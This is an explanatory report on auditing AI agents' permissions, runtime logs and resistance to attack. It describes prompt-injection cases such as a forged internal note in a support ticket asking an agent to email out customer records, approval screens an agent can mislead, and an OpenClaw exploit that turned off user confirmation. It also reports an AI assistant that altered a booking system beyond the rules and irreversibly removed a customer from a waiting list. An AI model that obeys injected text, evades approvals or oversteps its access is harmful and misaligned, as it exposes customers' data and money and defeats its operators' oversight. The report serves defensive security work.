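# Security Audits of AI Agents: Permissions, Runtime Behaviour and Adversarial Manipulation

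## AI agents and the three questions a security audit asks

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Companies use agents to write code, process invoices and answer customers. This work requires access to real systems, so an agent usually holds credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens) and can change things outside the conversation, for example by moving money, deleting files or sending mail.

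A security audit examines what could go wrong with an AI agent's access by asking three questions: what the agent is able to do, what it actually does, and what an attacker can make it do. Because of how agents work, each question needs its own kind of evidence, and the answer to one may be reassuring while the answer to another is alarming.

### One ticket through the loop

Suppose a company with 200,000 customers runs an agent that handles their support tickets. The agent has four tools, which are functions that the model can ask the surrounding program to run. The first reads tickets, which customers write. The second reads customer records, using a credential that gives access to the records of all 200,000 customers. The third issues refunds, and the fourth sends email to any address.

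A customer writes that the company charged her twice for one order. The program surrounding the model, which engineers call the harness, first assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, a description of the four tools, and a short message asking the agent to deal with the new ticket. The model responds with text, in this case a tool call, which is a structured request to run the ticket-reading function on this ticket's number. The harness runs the function, appends the ticket's text to the prompt, and queries the model again.

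This time the model requests the customer's record. The harness fetches and appends the record, which shows two charges of $40. The model's next two outputs are a request for a $40 refund and an email to the customer. It then produces a closing message with no tool call, and the loop stops. A run's trace is the ordered record of its inputs, tool calls, results, approvals and errors.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the whole history with every query, so a sentence that enters the prompt at the second step is still there at the fifth. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so the history may grow larger than the model can take in. Codex then replaces the history with a condensed version, and the model continues from that. To establish what the model was working from late in a long run, an auditor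 therefore needs both the condensed version and the original events.

### The parts that matter for security

The model only produces text, which affects the world only when the harness acts on it. The harness is therefore the natural place to set limits and keep records, but those limits may be missing. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent from the machine or network around it. Bolin explains, for example, that Codex's sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies, and tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions.

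Agents connect to many of those outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in this format, and it can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. Agents can also use skills, which are installable packages of instructions, and often code, for a particular task. Whoever writes a skill or runs an MCP server gains some influence over every agent that uses it.

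*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. The support agent has two of each. Hostile text enters through the retrieval tools and most of the damage happens through the execution tools, although reading a confidential record can be a breach in itself.

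A tool's credentials determine what it can access. With this company's credential, a function named "look up customer" can open every record in the database, even though its name suggests narrower access. The harness also keeps information from one run for use in later ones, which is called memory. If a false statement from Monday's ticket enters memory, it can affect the answer to somebody else's ticket on Thursday.

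### Instructions and data in one channel

By the third step of the double-charge case, the prompt contains text from the company, a database and a member of the public. The model processes all of it as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts this with databases. Attackers once slipped database commands into web forms, and programmers learned to send the command and the form's contents separately so that the database can never run the contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far.

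Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in an agent's input to change what the agent does. The injection is direct if the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect if the agent picks it up from content it reads. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. Against the support agent, an attacker would open an ordinary ticket and add a paragraph styled as an internal note, with a request to send ten other customers' records to an outside address. The harness would append that paragraph like any other ticket text. The attacker needs no account on the company's systems because the agent already has one, which is why David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy".

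Developers try to mark the difference by labelling each part of the prompt with a role, such as system, user or tool, and training models to give some roles more weight than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of those labels. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and trained them on identical passages under different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. When they labelled an entire conversation as user text, style overrode the label. The probes scored passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning at 85% on average for reasoning and 2% for user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

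The detailed probing used one small open model from 2025, with checks on several others, so the exact percentages will not carry over to newer systems. The overall pattern is consistent with the judgement in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering measures but do not provide a hard security boundary.

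Whether models will always be vulnerable to prompt injection depends on their architecture. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent all input in the same way and have no enforced separation between control and data. The proof doesn't cover models built differently, and *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tests one such design. It retrained two small models so that the system prompt, the user's input and the answer each ran in a separate stream, and compared them with versions trained on the same data in a single stream. Attacks succeeded less often against the separated versions on nearly every test. Mixing instructions and data in one channel therefore looks like a design choice that could change, but auditors have to assess agents as companies run them now.

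An attack does not have to contain an instruction. Kim and colleagues list malicious data as a separate route, in which the agent receives a false value, such as a wrong payment detail, and uses it as it would any other. A search of incoming tickets for suspicious commands would miss it.

### What counts as an audit

A security audit examines a system against stated requirements and produces findings backed by evidence that others can check. Three related activities are easily confused with it.

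Enforcement blocks an action. For example, the payment service may reject any refund above $200, or a person may have to approve each outgoing email. Auditors check whether the rule covers every route to the harm. OpenAI discusses an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and notes that if the agent has already read a sensitive record, requiring approval before sending does not undo that or close other permitted routes by which the contents could leave.

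Monitoring runs continuously and raises alarms, for example when the agent opens fifty records in an hour. The auditor wants to know whether the alarm would have gone off in the cases that matter, and whether anyone responded when it did. Capability evaluation measures skill, such as the share of tickets the agent resolves correctly. A high score is weak evidence of how the agent would handle forged tickets.

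The activities support one another. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that a checkpoint that intercepts actions can also write the records that a later audit depends on. They use "auditing" more narrowly than is usual in security work, to mean reconstructing past behaviour from trustworthy evidence, and "auditability" to mean the property of a system that makes this possible. From here on, this report uses the wider sense of "auditing", which also includes examining an agent's access before it has done anything and deliberately attacking it.

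### Three questions and four sets

The permissions audit examines what an agent can do and whether it needs that ability. The runtime audit examines what the agent did, using records of its real operation, either during a run or afterwards. The adversarial audit searches for inputs that make the agent break its rules, under a threat model, which defines who the attacker is and what they can control. These are working categories, not a published standard. The closest published scheme, by Nian and colleagues, groups mechanisms by when they act, into detecting, enforcing and recovering.

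An Australian incident suggests that an audit should ask the second question separately from the third, because an agent can cause harm without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The account mentions no attacker, and a search for hostile inputs might well have missed this behaviour because the user's request was ordinary.

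To keep the three questions apart, this section defines four sets of action sequences. Each set is drawn from all the sequences that might occur in a run of an agent with a fixed configuration, meaning the same model, standing instructions, tools, credentials and enforced limits. The sets are an aid to explanation, not a result from the literature.

| Set | Sequences that belong to it | Example from the support agent |
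|---|---|---|
| Needed (N) | Those that the agent's tasks require | Read a ticket, read its author's record, refund a double charge, email the author |
| Possible (P) | Those that the tools, credentials and enforced limits allow, whatever the model outputs | Read every customer record and email them all to a stranger |
| Inducible (I) | Those that the agent would carry out, at least occasionally, on some input that could reach it | Email out ten customers' records, if a forged note in a ticket can ever succeed |
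| Observed (O) | Those that the agent has carried out | The $40 refund |

The sets contain sequences because harm often comes from a combination of actions. Reading a record and sending an email are each routine, but reading one customer's record and emailing it to another is a breach. OpenAI likewise advises reviewers to examine each capability alone and then together with the others.

Every observed sequence followed from some input, so it is also inducible. No input can make the agent exceed its access, so every inducible sequence is also possible. In symbols, O ⊆ I ⊆ P. The first inclusion holds only if "inducible" covers sequences that follow from honest inputs as well as hostile ones, and if inputs include anything earlier runs left in memory. For example, the gym assistant's booking belongs in I even though nobody was attacking. An adversarial audit explores the part of I that its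 chosen attacker can reach.

Over-privilege, meaning authority that an agent holds but does not need, is P minus N. For the double-charge ticket, the agent needed one customer record and could open 199,999 others. Parts of N may fall outside the other sets, because a company may forget to grant a permission that a task requires, or the model may be too weak to finish a job it is permitted to do.

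An auditor knows some of the sets better than others. P follows in principle from the configuration, although working out all the combinations is hard. The auditor knows O only as far as the records go, and has no list of the sequences in I. One successful attack proves that a sequence belongs to I, but even a hundred failed attempts don't rule it out. All of this holds for only one configuration at a time. OpenAI notes that a connector that can only read today may gain the power to write after an update, which would change P.

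### The same activities in the guidance of 2026

Government agencies and AI companies published many guides to agents during 2026, and their advice covers all three activities under other names. The most official document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) a day later. The document advises organisations to limit an agent's privileges to the minimum its task requires. Under the single heading "Monitoring and auditing", it recommends regular checks for drift in privileges, human and automated review of logs, and red team exercises, in which testers play the attacker.

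One of its scenarios resembles the invented company. An organisation runs an agent that sorts support tickets. The organisation adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier and gives it broad access at start-up without a proper review. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A permissions audit could have caught the broad access before anyone exploited it, and a runtime audit could have traced what the attacker did next.

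In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed minimum permissions, continuous monitoring with logging, and regular red teaming together. OpenAI's August checklist has the same elements: authority that fits the task, the ability to see who authorised an action and what changed, and tests with malicious instructions in retrieved content. Google's *Focus on Agents* treats permissions as a separate control from observability, which it defines as logging an agent's actions and reasoning. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends restricting an agent's scope, keeping audit logs where appropriate, and testing against simulated attackers.

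There is much more agreement on what to do than on how to do it or what result would be good enough. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks or methods of adversarial testing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further, writing that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible" because existing evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions.

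## The permissions audit: what an agent is able to do

A permissions audit estimates P, the sequences of actions an agent's access allows, and compares it with N, the sequences its tasks need. The result doesn't depend on how the model usually behaves, so the audit counts every record the support agent's credential can open, even if the agent has only ever opened one per ticket.

A permissions audit measures an agent against the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which limits the damage a bug or an intruder can do. A payroll program does the same job every month, but an agent's job changes with each request, and the privileges it needs change too. This causes much of the difficulty in auditing agents.

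### Listing what the agent can reach

Auditors start by listing the agent's tools, credentials, data, network routes and memory, and any other agents it can hand work to. The support agent's list is short.

| Part of the agent | What it reaches | What the double-charge ticket required |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket tool | Text from any member of the public | One ticket |
| Record tool and its credential | 200,000 customer records | One record |
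| Refund tool | Any customer's payments | $40 back on one order |
| Email tool, the only route to outside networks | Any address | The customer's address |
| Memory | Later runs, on other people's tickets | Nothing |
| Other agents | None | None |

The auditor should fill in the middle column from the systems that grant access, such as the database's list of who may read what, rather than from the tools' names.

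The inventory should also include the agent's control interface and configuration file. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a case from January 2026 involving OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines. A security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces left open on the public internet. The researcher could read the credentials for connected applications in the configuration file. By typing requests into the chat window, the researcher also got the agent to run its skills and gained root access (full administrator control) inside its container. Anyone who found such an interface could use the agent's permissions and those of every service connected to it.

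A tool may also do more than its author intended. Suppose a calculator tool passes the model's text to Python's `eval` function, which runs whatever code it receives. The agent can then run programs, even though the inventory lists only a calculator. Auditors look for such cases with static analysis, which examines code without running it.

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a static analyser for agents. It finds the functions that developers have marked as tools and treats their arguments as tainted, because an outsider might control them. It then maps how values move through each function and searches for a path from a tainted value to a dangerous operation, such as `eval`, a shell command or a database query. If the code cleans the value on the way, the analyser assigns the finding much lower confidence. It also searches for credentials using more than 40 patterns for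 keys and connection strings, and discards matches that are not random enough to be real keys. Finally, it reads MCP configuration files and flags problems such as overly broad file access, servers from unverified sources and missing authentication.

The team tested the tool on 22 samples of agent software containing 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised 6 false positives, all from MCP checks that flagged safe settings. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, raised no false positives but found only 10 and 11 of the vulnerabilities, largely because they have no rules for MCP files or for the ways agents build prompts. The 95% detection rate probably overstates the tool's performance somewhat, because the same people wrote the tool and the benchmark, and 42 vulnerabilities is a small number.

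The analyser's limits matter more to an auditor than the exact score. It traces data only within each function, so it would catch the support agent's record tool putting the model's text straight into a database query, but it could miss the connection if the tool passed the text to a helper function that ran the query. It runs the full analysis only on Python and uses only pattern matching for JavaScript and TypeScript. It doesn't try out any injected instructions. It also couldn't detect that the support agent's credential opens 200,000 records, because that grant is stored in the database, not in the code.

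### Following the combinations

The inventory lists abilities one at a time, but an agent's effective authority is everything it can bring about with them, alone or in combination. To work this out, the auditor checks which tools could accept what each tool can return. For the support agent, this check shows that it can email customer records outside the company, although no tool description mentions disclosure. Because "any address" includes addresses inside the company, the agent can also open IT requests if the IT desk has a mailbox that opens them automatically.

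Combinations of permissions are especially risky when one party supplies the authority and another chooses the target. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost the billing data.

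Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user with no right to access the billing file would have no ticket for it to give.

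The support agent makes the same mistake as the compiler. The company supplies the database credential, but text in a ticket can influence which customer number the agent looks up. To apply Hardy's remedy, the harness would give the record tool a separate token for each ticket that opens only the record of the customer who wrote that ticket.

### When the combinations can't all be checked

Auditors cannot rely on a single program to read any agent's configuration and report every right the agent could ever obtain. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that no such program can work for every system.

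Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell holds the subject's rights to that object. Commands change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, carries out some basic operations. Lecture notes from Kent State University list six of these: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. A leak occurs if some series of commands gives a subject a right it shouldn't have.

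The proof constructs a table whose commands imitate the steps of an arbitrary computer program, using the cells as memory, so that a right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. A method that could always determine whether a right will leak could therefore determine whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible. The construction requires commands that can keep creating new subjects or objects. If no command can create any, the table has a fixed size and finitely many possible contents, and a computer could in principle search them all.

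The theorem is no obstacle for the support agent. None of its four tools can grant a right, change a setting or start another agent. If no mailbox it can write to grants access automatically, the agent ends every run with the rights it started with, and the auditor can read those rights from the configuration.

The theorem matters for an agent with a shell, a command line where it can write and run new programs. It also matters if the agent can edit its own settings or create sub-agents and pass rights to them, because the table then changes as the agent works. MITRE describes an OpenClaw flaw from February 2026 in which one click on a malicious link let an attacker rewrite the agent's configuration, turn off user confirmation and run commands on the host machine. An audit of the settings before the click would have recorded a confirmation step that the attack then turned off.

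Even in these cases, the theorem rules out only a method that gives the exact answer for every system. An auditor can still safely overestimate what an agent with a shell can do by assuming it can do whatever its operating-system account can do. If that is alarming, the company can give the agent an account with fewer permissions.

Designers can also choose rules that keep the question answerable. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a specific system, presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976, whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents that change and delegate over time, takes a similar approach by letting an agent pass on its grant unchanged or narrowed, but never widened. Any limit on an agent's grant therefore applies to everything it passes down, however many sub-agents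 it creates.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Auditors with little time can look first for combinations of capabilities known to be dangerous. In June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

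In October 2025, Meta turned the idea into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within a session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, the agent should act only under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, since it covers actions like refunds and deletions as well as leaks.

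The main objection to both tests is that many useful agents, including the support agent, have all three properties. An agent that answers customers has to read what strangers write, look at their accounts and then reply or pay. MITRE lists it as a weakness of OpenClaw that a single agent takes in untrusted input and carries out high-privilege actions, but people install OpenClaw because it does both. If an auditor's only recommendation is to remove one of the three properties, the company may reasonably answer that it would no longer have a product.

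Two properties can also be enough to cause harm. A forged complaint can lead to an undeserved refund if the agent takes untrusted input and can make payments, even if no private data is involved.

The count also leaves out how far each ability reaches. Suppose the company restricts the email tool to the address of whoever opened the ticket. The trifecta is still complete, because that person may be the attacker, who could ask for other customers' records in the reply. If the company also restricts the record tool to the ticket author's own record, an attacker can obtain only their own data. The agent still has all three properties, but most of the danger is gone. The two tests are good for identifying agents that need a closer review, which has to consider how much each tool can do.

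### Comparing authority with need

The company's engineers might object to counting the unused customer records as over-privilege, because any customer may write in and the agent will need nearly all of the records over the years. The credential is justified for the agent's role, but it gives far more access than a single ticket requires.

The single ticket is the better standard for judging an agent's access. An employee with the same access would need months to read 200,000 records, and colleagues might notice, but an agent could go through them in one bad run. The company can meet this stricter standard and still serve every customer if the database releases only the record that belongs to the open ticket.

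Someone still has to determine which permissions each task needs. Asking a language model to list them is risky. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a study in which frontier models both left out permissions that the work required and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Companies can also trim permissions based on records of what the agent has used.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement of over-privilege for particular tasks, and it looks at skills. One example is "deep-work", a skill that tracks and charts work sessions. When a user asks for last week's chart, the skill only needs to read some local records and display the result. It also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer, its network settings and its command history.

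Wu and colleagues count an action *a* as over-privileged for a request *p* if the request does not authorise it or the task does not need it:

over-privileged(a, p) = not authorised(a, p) **or** unnecessary(a, p)

One way to test whether an agent's action was necessary is to remove it and run the task again. The action was unnecessary if the second run still achieves the user's goal and keeps the core steps and side effects that the request calls for.

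To apply this at scale, SkillScope first maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts as a graph of which leads to which. A language model picks out actions that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose. For each one, the system writes user requests that should lead the agent to that action, and runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once with the action and once without. A model then judges from the two traces whether the request authorised the action and whether the task could be completed without it. Replacing the second run with a model's opinion based on the skill's text lowered the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 94.5% to 79.2%.

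Wu and colleagues collected 68,312 distinct, working skills from public marketplaces. SkillScope confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 of them, nearly one in ten. In 5,541 of those, the behaviour came at least partly from the written instructions, and in 1,498 at least partly from code. A scan of the code alone would therefore have missed most of the 6,590 over-privileged skills.

The team manually checked 300 of the skills that SkillScope had flagged and, after weighting the sample to match the whole collection, estimated that 94.16% of the detections were correct. On a separate set of 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 benign ones.

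These results are hard to reconcile. A false-alarm rate of 6% across the whole collection would make more than half of the 6,590 detections wrong. The most likely explanation is that the benign skills in the labelled set were harder to classify than average, because the team had balanced that set across categories and kinds of operation. If so, the check of 300 actual detections is the better guide to the marketplace figure.

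The definition is also broad. If the support agent wrote each refund to an accounting log, a strict judge might call that step unnecessary because the customer would get her money without it. A company has needs that don't appear in any customer's request, and an auditor has to add them to the list.

In some industries, unused permissions are a problem even if nothing goes wrong. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of applicants for a US consumer credit product. The access-management system was built around employees with defined duties and could not tie a credential to one agent's task. The agents therefore ran on service accounts with far more permissions than any single task required. Access reviewers found grants that no role justified. The resulting audit finding was based on these excess permissions alone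 and involved no tool abuse.

Guda and colleagues also argue that such an agent puts its operator in breach of Article 26 of the EU AI Act before any attack occurs. This is their own reading of the duty to use high-risk systems as instructed, which applies to systems of this kind only from 2 December 2027. The adverse finding in the access review is better supported, although it comes from one deployment described by its builders.

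### Access to a tool and permission for its arguments

A list of tools determines whether the support agent can issue refunds, but not how much it can refund or to whom. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether common software for building agents enforces such limits, using the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it.

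These frameworks often check the form of the values, but this is a much weaker check. It would reject a refund of "forty" but accept a refund of 4,000 to a stranger's account. In a simulated shop, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed tool call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's, and the framework carried it out. Developers can add the missing check themselves, so his finding concerns the defaults. An auditor who encounters one of these frameworks should look for the added check and record a finding if there isn't one.

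Mellafe Zuvic's own version of the check, ScopeGate, refuses a call unless the tool is on the policy's list, the restricted arguments have approved values, and any amount of money is within a set limit. Where the policy requires it, a call must also carry a key that prevents the same action from running twice. Small mistakes in such code can make the check ineffective. An early version tested whether an amount was above the limit, so it let through "not a number", a special value for which every such comparison is false. The corrected version requires a finite number within the permitted range. It blocked all 48 attempts in a fixed test set and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that saw the reasons for each refusal and tried again. Mellafe Zuvic describes these results as evidence about the attacks he tried, not as a general proof.

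Three rules of this kind would greatly restrict what the support agent can do. The record tool opens only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, the refund tool returns no more than that customer paid and only to the original card, and the email tool writes only to the address on file. The permitted values must come from the ticketing and payment systems, because if the model supplied them, an injected instruction could change the limit along with the call. If the ticketing system identifies customers reliably, P then no longer includes mass disclosure, whatever the model outputs.

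Fixed rules suit an agent whose tasks are similar, but a general assistant may need to email a colleague in one task and send nothing in the next. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads each user request and writes rules listing the permitted tools and argument values for that task. Ordinary software then blocks every call that matches no rule. As the agent gathers more information, the model proposes changes to the rules. An SMT solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, checks whether a change would allow anything new. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect at once, while those that expand them require approval.

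In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The tasks are to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the rules narrow to allow posting only to that account. One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this instruction causes the model that writes the rules to propose allowing the forward, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse it.

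Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo required approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to Progent. Progent governs only tool calls, so it does nothing about harmful text in the agent's answer. Its guarantees also depend on correct and complete rules, and a malicious tool result might lead the update mechanism to relax them. The approval step guards against this only if the approver is careful. Progent can also approve every expansion of permissions automatically, and an auditor who finds that setting should not rely on the rules to limit the agent.

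Even perfect rules apply to only one call at a time, and Zabolotnii points out that each call can be permitted while the evidence behind it is out of date. If an employee has already refunded the $40 by hand and the agent is working from a copy of the record from before that refund, a second refund may satisfy every rule about amount and recipient.

### What a human approval covers

Companies often handle the remaining risk by having a person approve important actions. An auditor then has to establish what each approval allows the agent to do. If the approver saw a description written by the agent, and the software recorded only that someone approved the run, the agent can take a different action from the one the approver had in mind.

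Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose a two-part test in *Approve What, Exactly?*. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not produce the approval itself and the approval is tied to exactly the action that runs. They compare this with European payment rules, under which the code a customer enters is valid for one amount and one payee.

The researchers examined ten software packages for running agents and could measure binding, the tie between the approved call and the call that runs, for eight approval mechanisms. Three ran exactly the approved call. One resisted changes made through the normal route for resuming a run, but someone able to write to the stored session could still alter the call. With the other four, the action could change between approval and execution. None of the seven mechanisms tested for flooding limited how many requests an agent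 could raise in a run, so an agent could keep asking until a tired approver gave in.

Approval also depends on what the approver sees. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, a user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All fifteen approved the email when they read the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all fifteen refused when trusted software displayed the full call. Over a wider set of cases, the trusted display raised the share of attacks that the models caught from 30% to 98%, although they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how often people would notice.

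For the support agent, a sound approval screen would show the amount, order and destination card from the tool call, and the payment service would accept only the approved call. A message reading "Approve refund for duplicate charge?" omits these details, so approving it doesn't authorise a specific refund.

### Whether the code enforces the limits

Suppose the support agent's standing instructions tell it to refer refunds above $200 to a manager. If the limit exists only in those instructions, the refund tool will still accept $5,000, so the limit removes nothing from P. The auditor should find the code or setting that rejects larger refunds and test it by sending a $201 request to a test copy of the tool without going through the model.

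The code that enforces permissions can itself be faulty. A permission check might run after the action it should prevent, or a program might run a new skill's set-up code before checking whether the skill is allowed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, looked for such faults in OpenClaw, whose maintainers published 602 security advisories between the end of January and the middle of May 2026. The team recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of them. The most common class, with 77 cases, was authorisation bypass, in which the software allows a request that its own rules should stop.

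The team used the 229 advisories published before April to write ClawAudit, a set of detection rules for two general code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. They then tested the rules once on the 217 later advisories. With these rules, Semgrep's detection rate rose from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. The scoring was generous, since a scanner received credit for any warning in a file that the fix changed, even if the warning was about something else.

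On a current copy of OpenClaw, each scanner produced around 3,500 warnings. The team checked 25 from each and judged three from each scanner correct, a precision of 12%, though the sample is small. All six correct warnings came from narrow rules, such as one that looks for a sandbox switched off by default. The rules that fired most often produced none of them. An auditor short of time could start with the narrow rules.

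The scanners did worst on faults that aren't visible in the code. When a list of forbidden commands or addresses lacked an entry, Semgrep with the new rules caught 37.5% of cases and CodeQL caught 50%. An incomplete list looks the same as a complete one to anyone who doesn't know what the company meant to forbid.

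## The runtime audit: what an agent actually does

A runtime audit examines O, the sequences of actions an agent has carried out. Its main evidence is the trace, so the auditor first has to establish whether the trace can support a finding. A company may keep millions of log entries and still be unable to tell whether its agent broke a particular rule.

### What the record has to contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al., April 2026) starts from the finding an auditor needs, written as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The action is s, its context is c, ν is the verdict on whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is the record's protection against tampering. Each part corresponds to one of five dimensions of auditability.

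| Dimension | The auditor's question | A gap in the support agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | A refund appears without its amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The sent email appears, but not an earlier version that a check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the action complied? | The log omits which customer record the agent read |
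| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the refund tool but not the person who approved the refund |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Any database administrator can edit old entries |

A log can include every action and still be poor evidence. Suppose the fields needed to reconstruct a tool call are the tool's name, arguments, result and time. A log that keeps only names and times covers 100% of the calls, but its fidelity, the average share of the necessary fields it preserves, is 50%.

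Lifecycle coverage concerns the steps between the visible actions. If a policy check blocked the support agent's first email and the agent reworded it and got it approved, the auditor needs to see the blocked attempt to judge whether the agent was working around the check. Condensing a long history is another such step. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which condensing programs kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. If condensing removes the company's instruction never to refund gift cards and the agent then refunds one, a log of tool calls will show the improper refund but not its cause.

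Finding the step that caused a failure is hard even with a fairly full trace. On a benchmark of failures in teams of agents, the best of three early methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases, according to Shah and Kathrotia. Nian and colleagues partly remedy lost logs by embedding a faint statistical signal in each agent's writing, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, this method attributed 82% to 87% of the word fragments correctly. It can't restore a missing tool argument or show whether anyone tampered with a record.

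### How one missing field can make a policy undecidable

Checking a policy against a log can show that the agent complied, that it violated the policy, or that the log has too little information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable from a log if a field that the policy needs is missing from every entry that could bear on the policy.

The proof is that deciding the policy requires every field in F to appear in at least one relevant entry, so the policy cannot be decided if a field is missing from all of them. The researchers say this is "not a deep result", but it has a serious consequence, because adding more entries of the same kind can never make up for the missing field.

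Here is a log of the double-charge ticket.

| Time | Call | Details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Read ticket | Ticket 5512, written by customer 81204 |
| 10:02:14 | Read customer record | Success |
| 10:02:19 | Issue refund | $40 on order 7731, success |
| 10:02:23 | Send email | To the address on file for customer 81204 |

The company's policy is that the agent may read only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket. To check this, the auditor needs to know who wrote the ticket and whose record the agent opened, but the log shows only who wrote the ticket. The correct refund suggests that the agent opened the right record but doesn't prove it, and more entries of this kind wouldn't prove it either. Adding the customer number to the second line would let the auditor check future runs. Past runs can be checked only if the database kept its own log of who read what.

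Real agent logs can lack information that a monitor needs. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that ran existing agent traces through a monitor with rules about sequences of actions. The traces rarely recorded approvals and never recorded timestamps, so the monitor couldn't distinguish an approved risky action from an unapproved one. It flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

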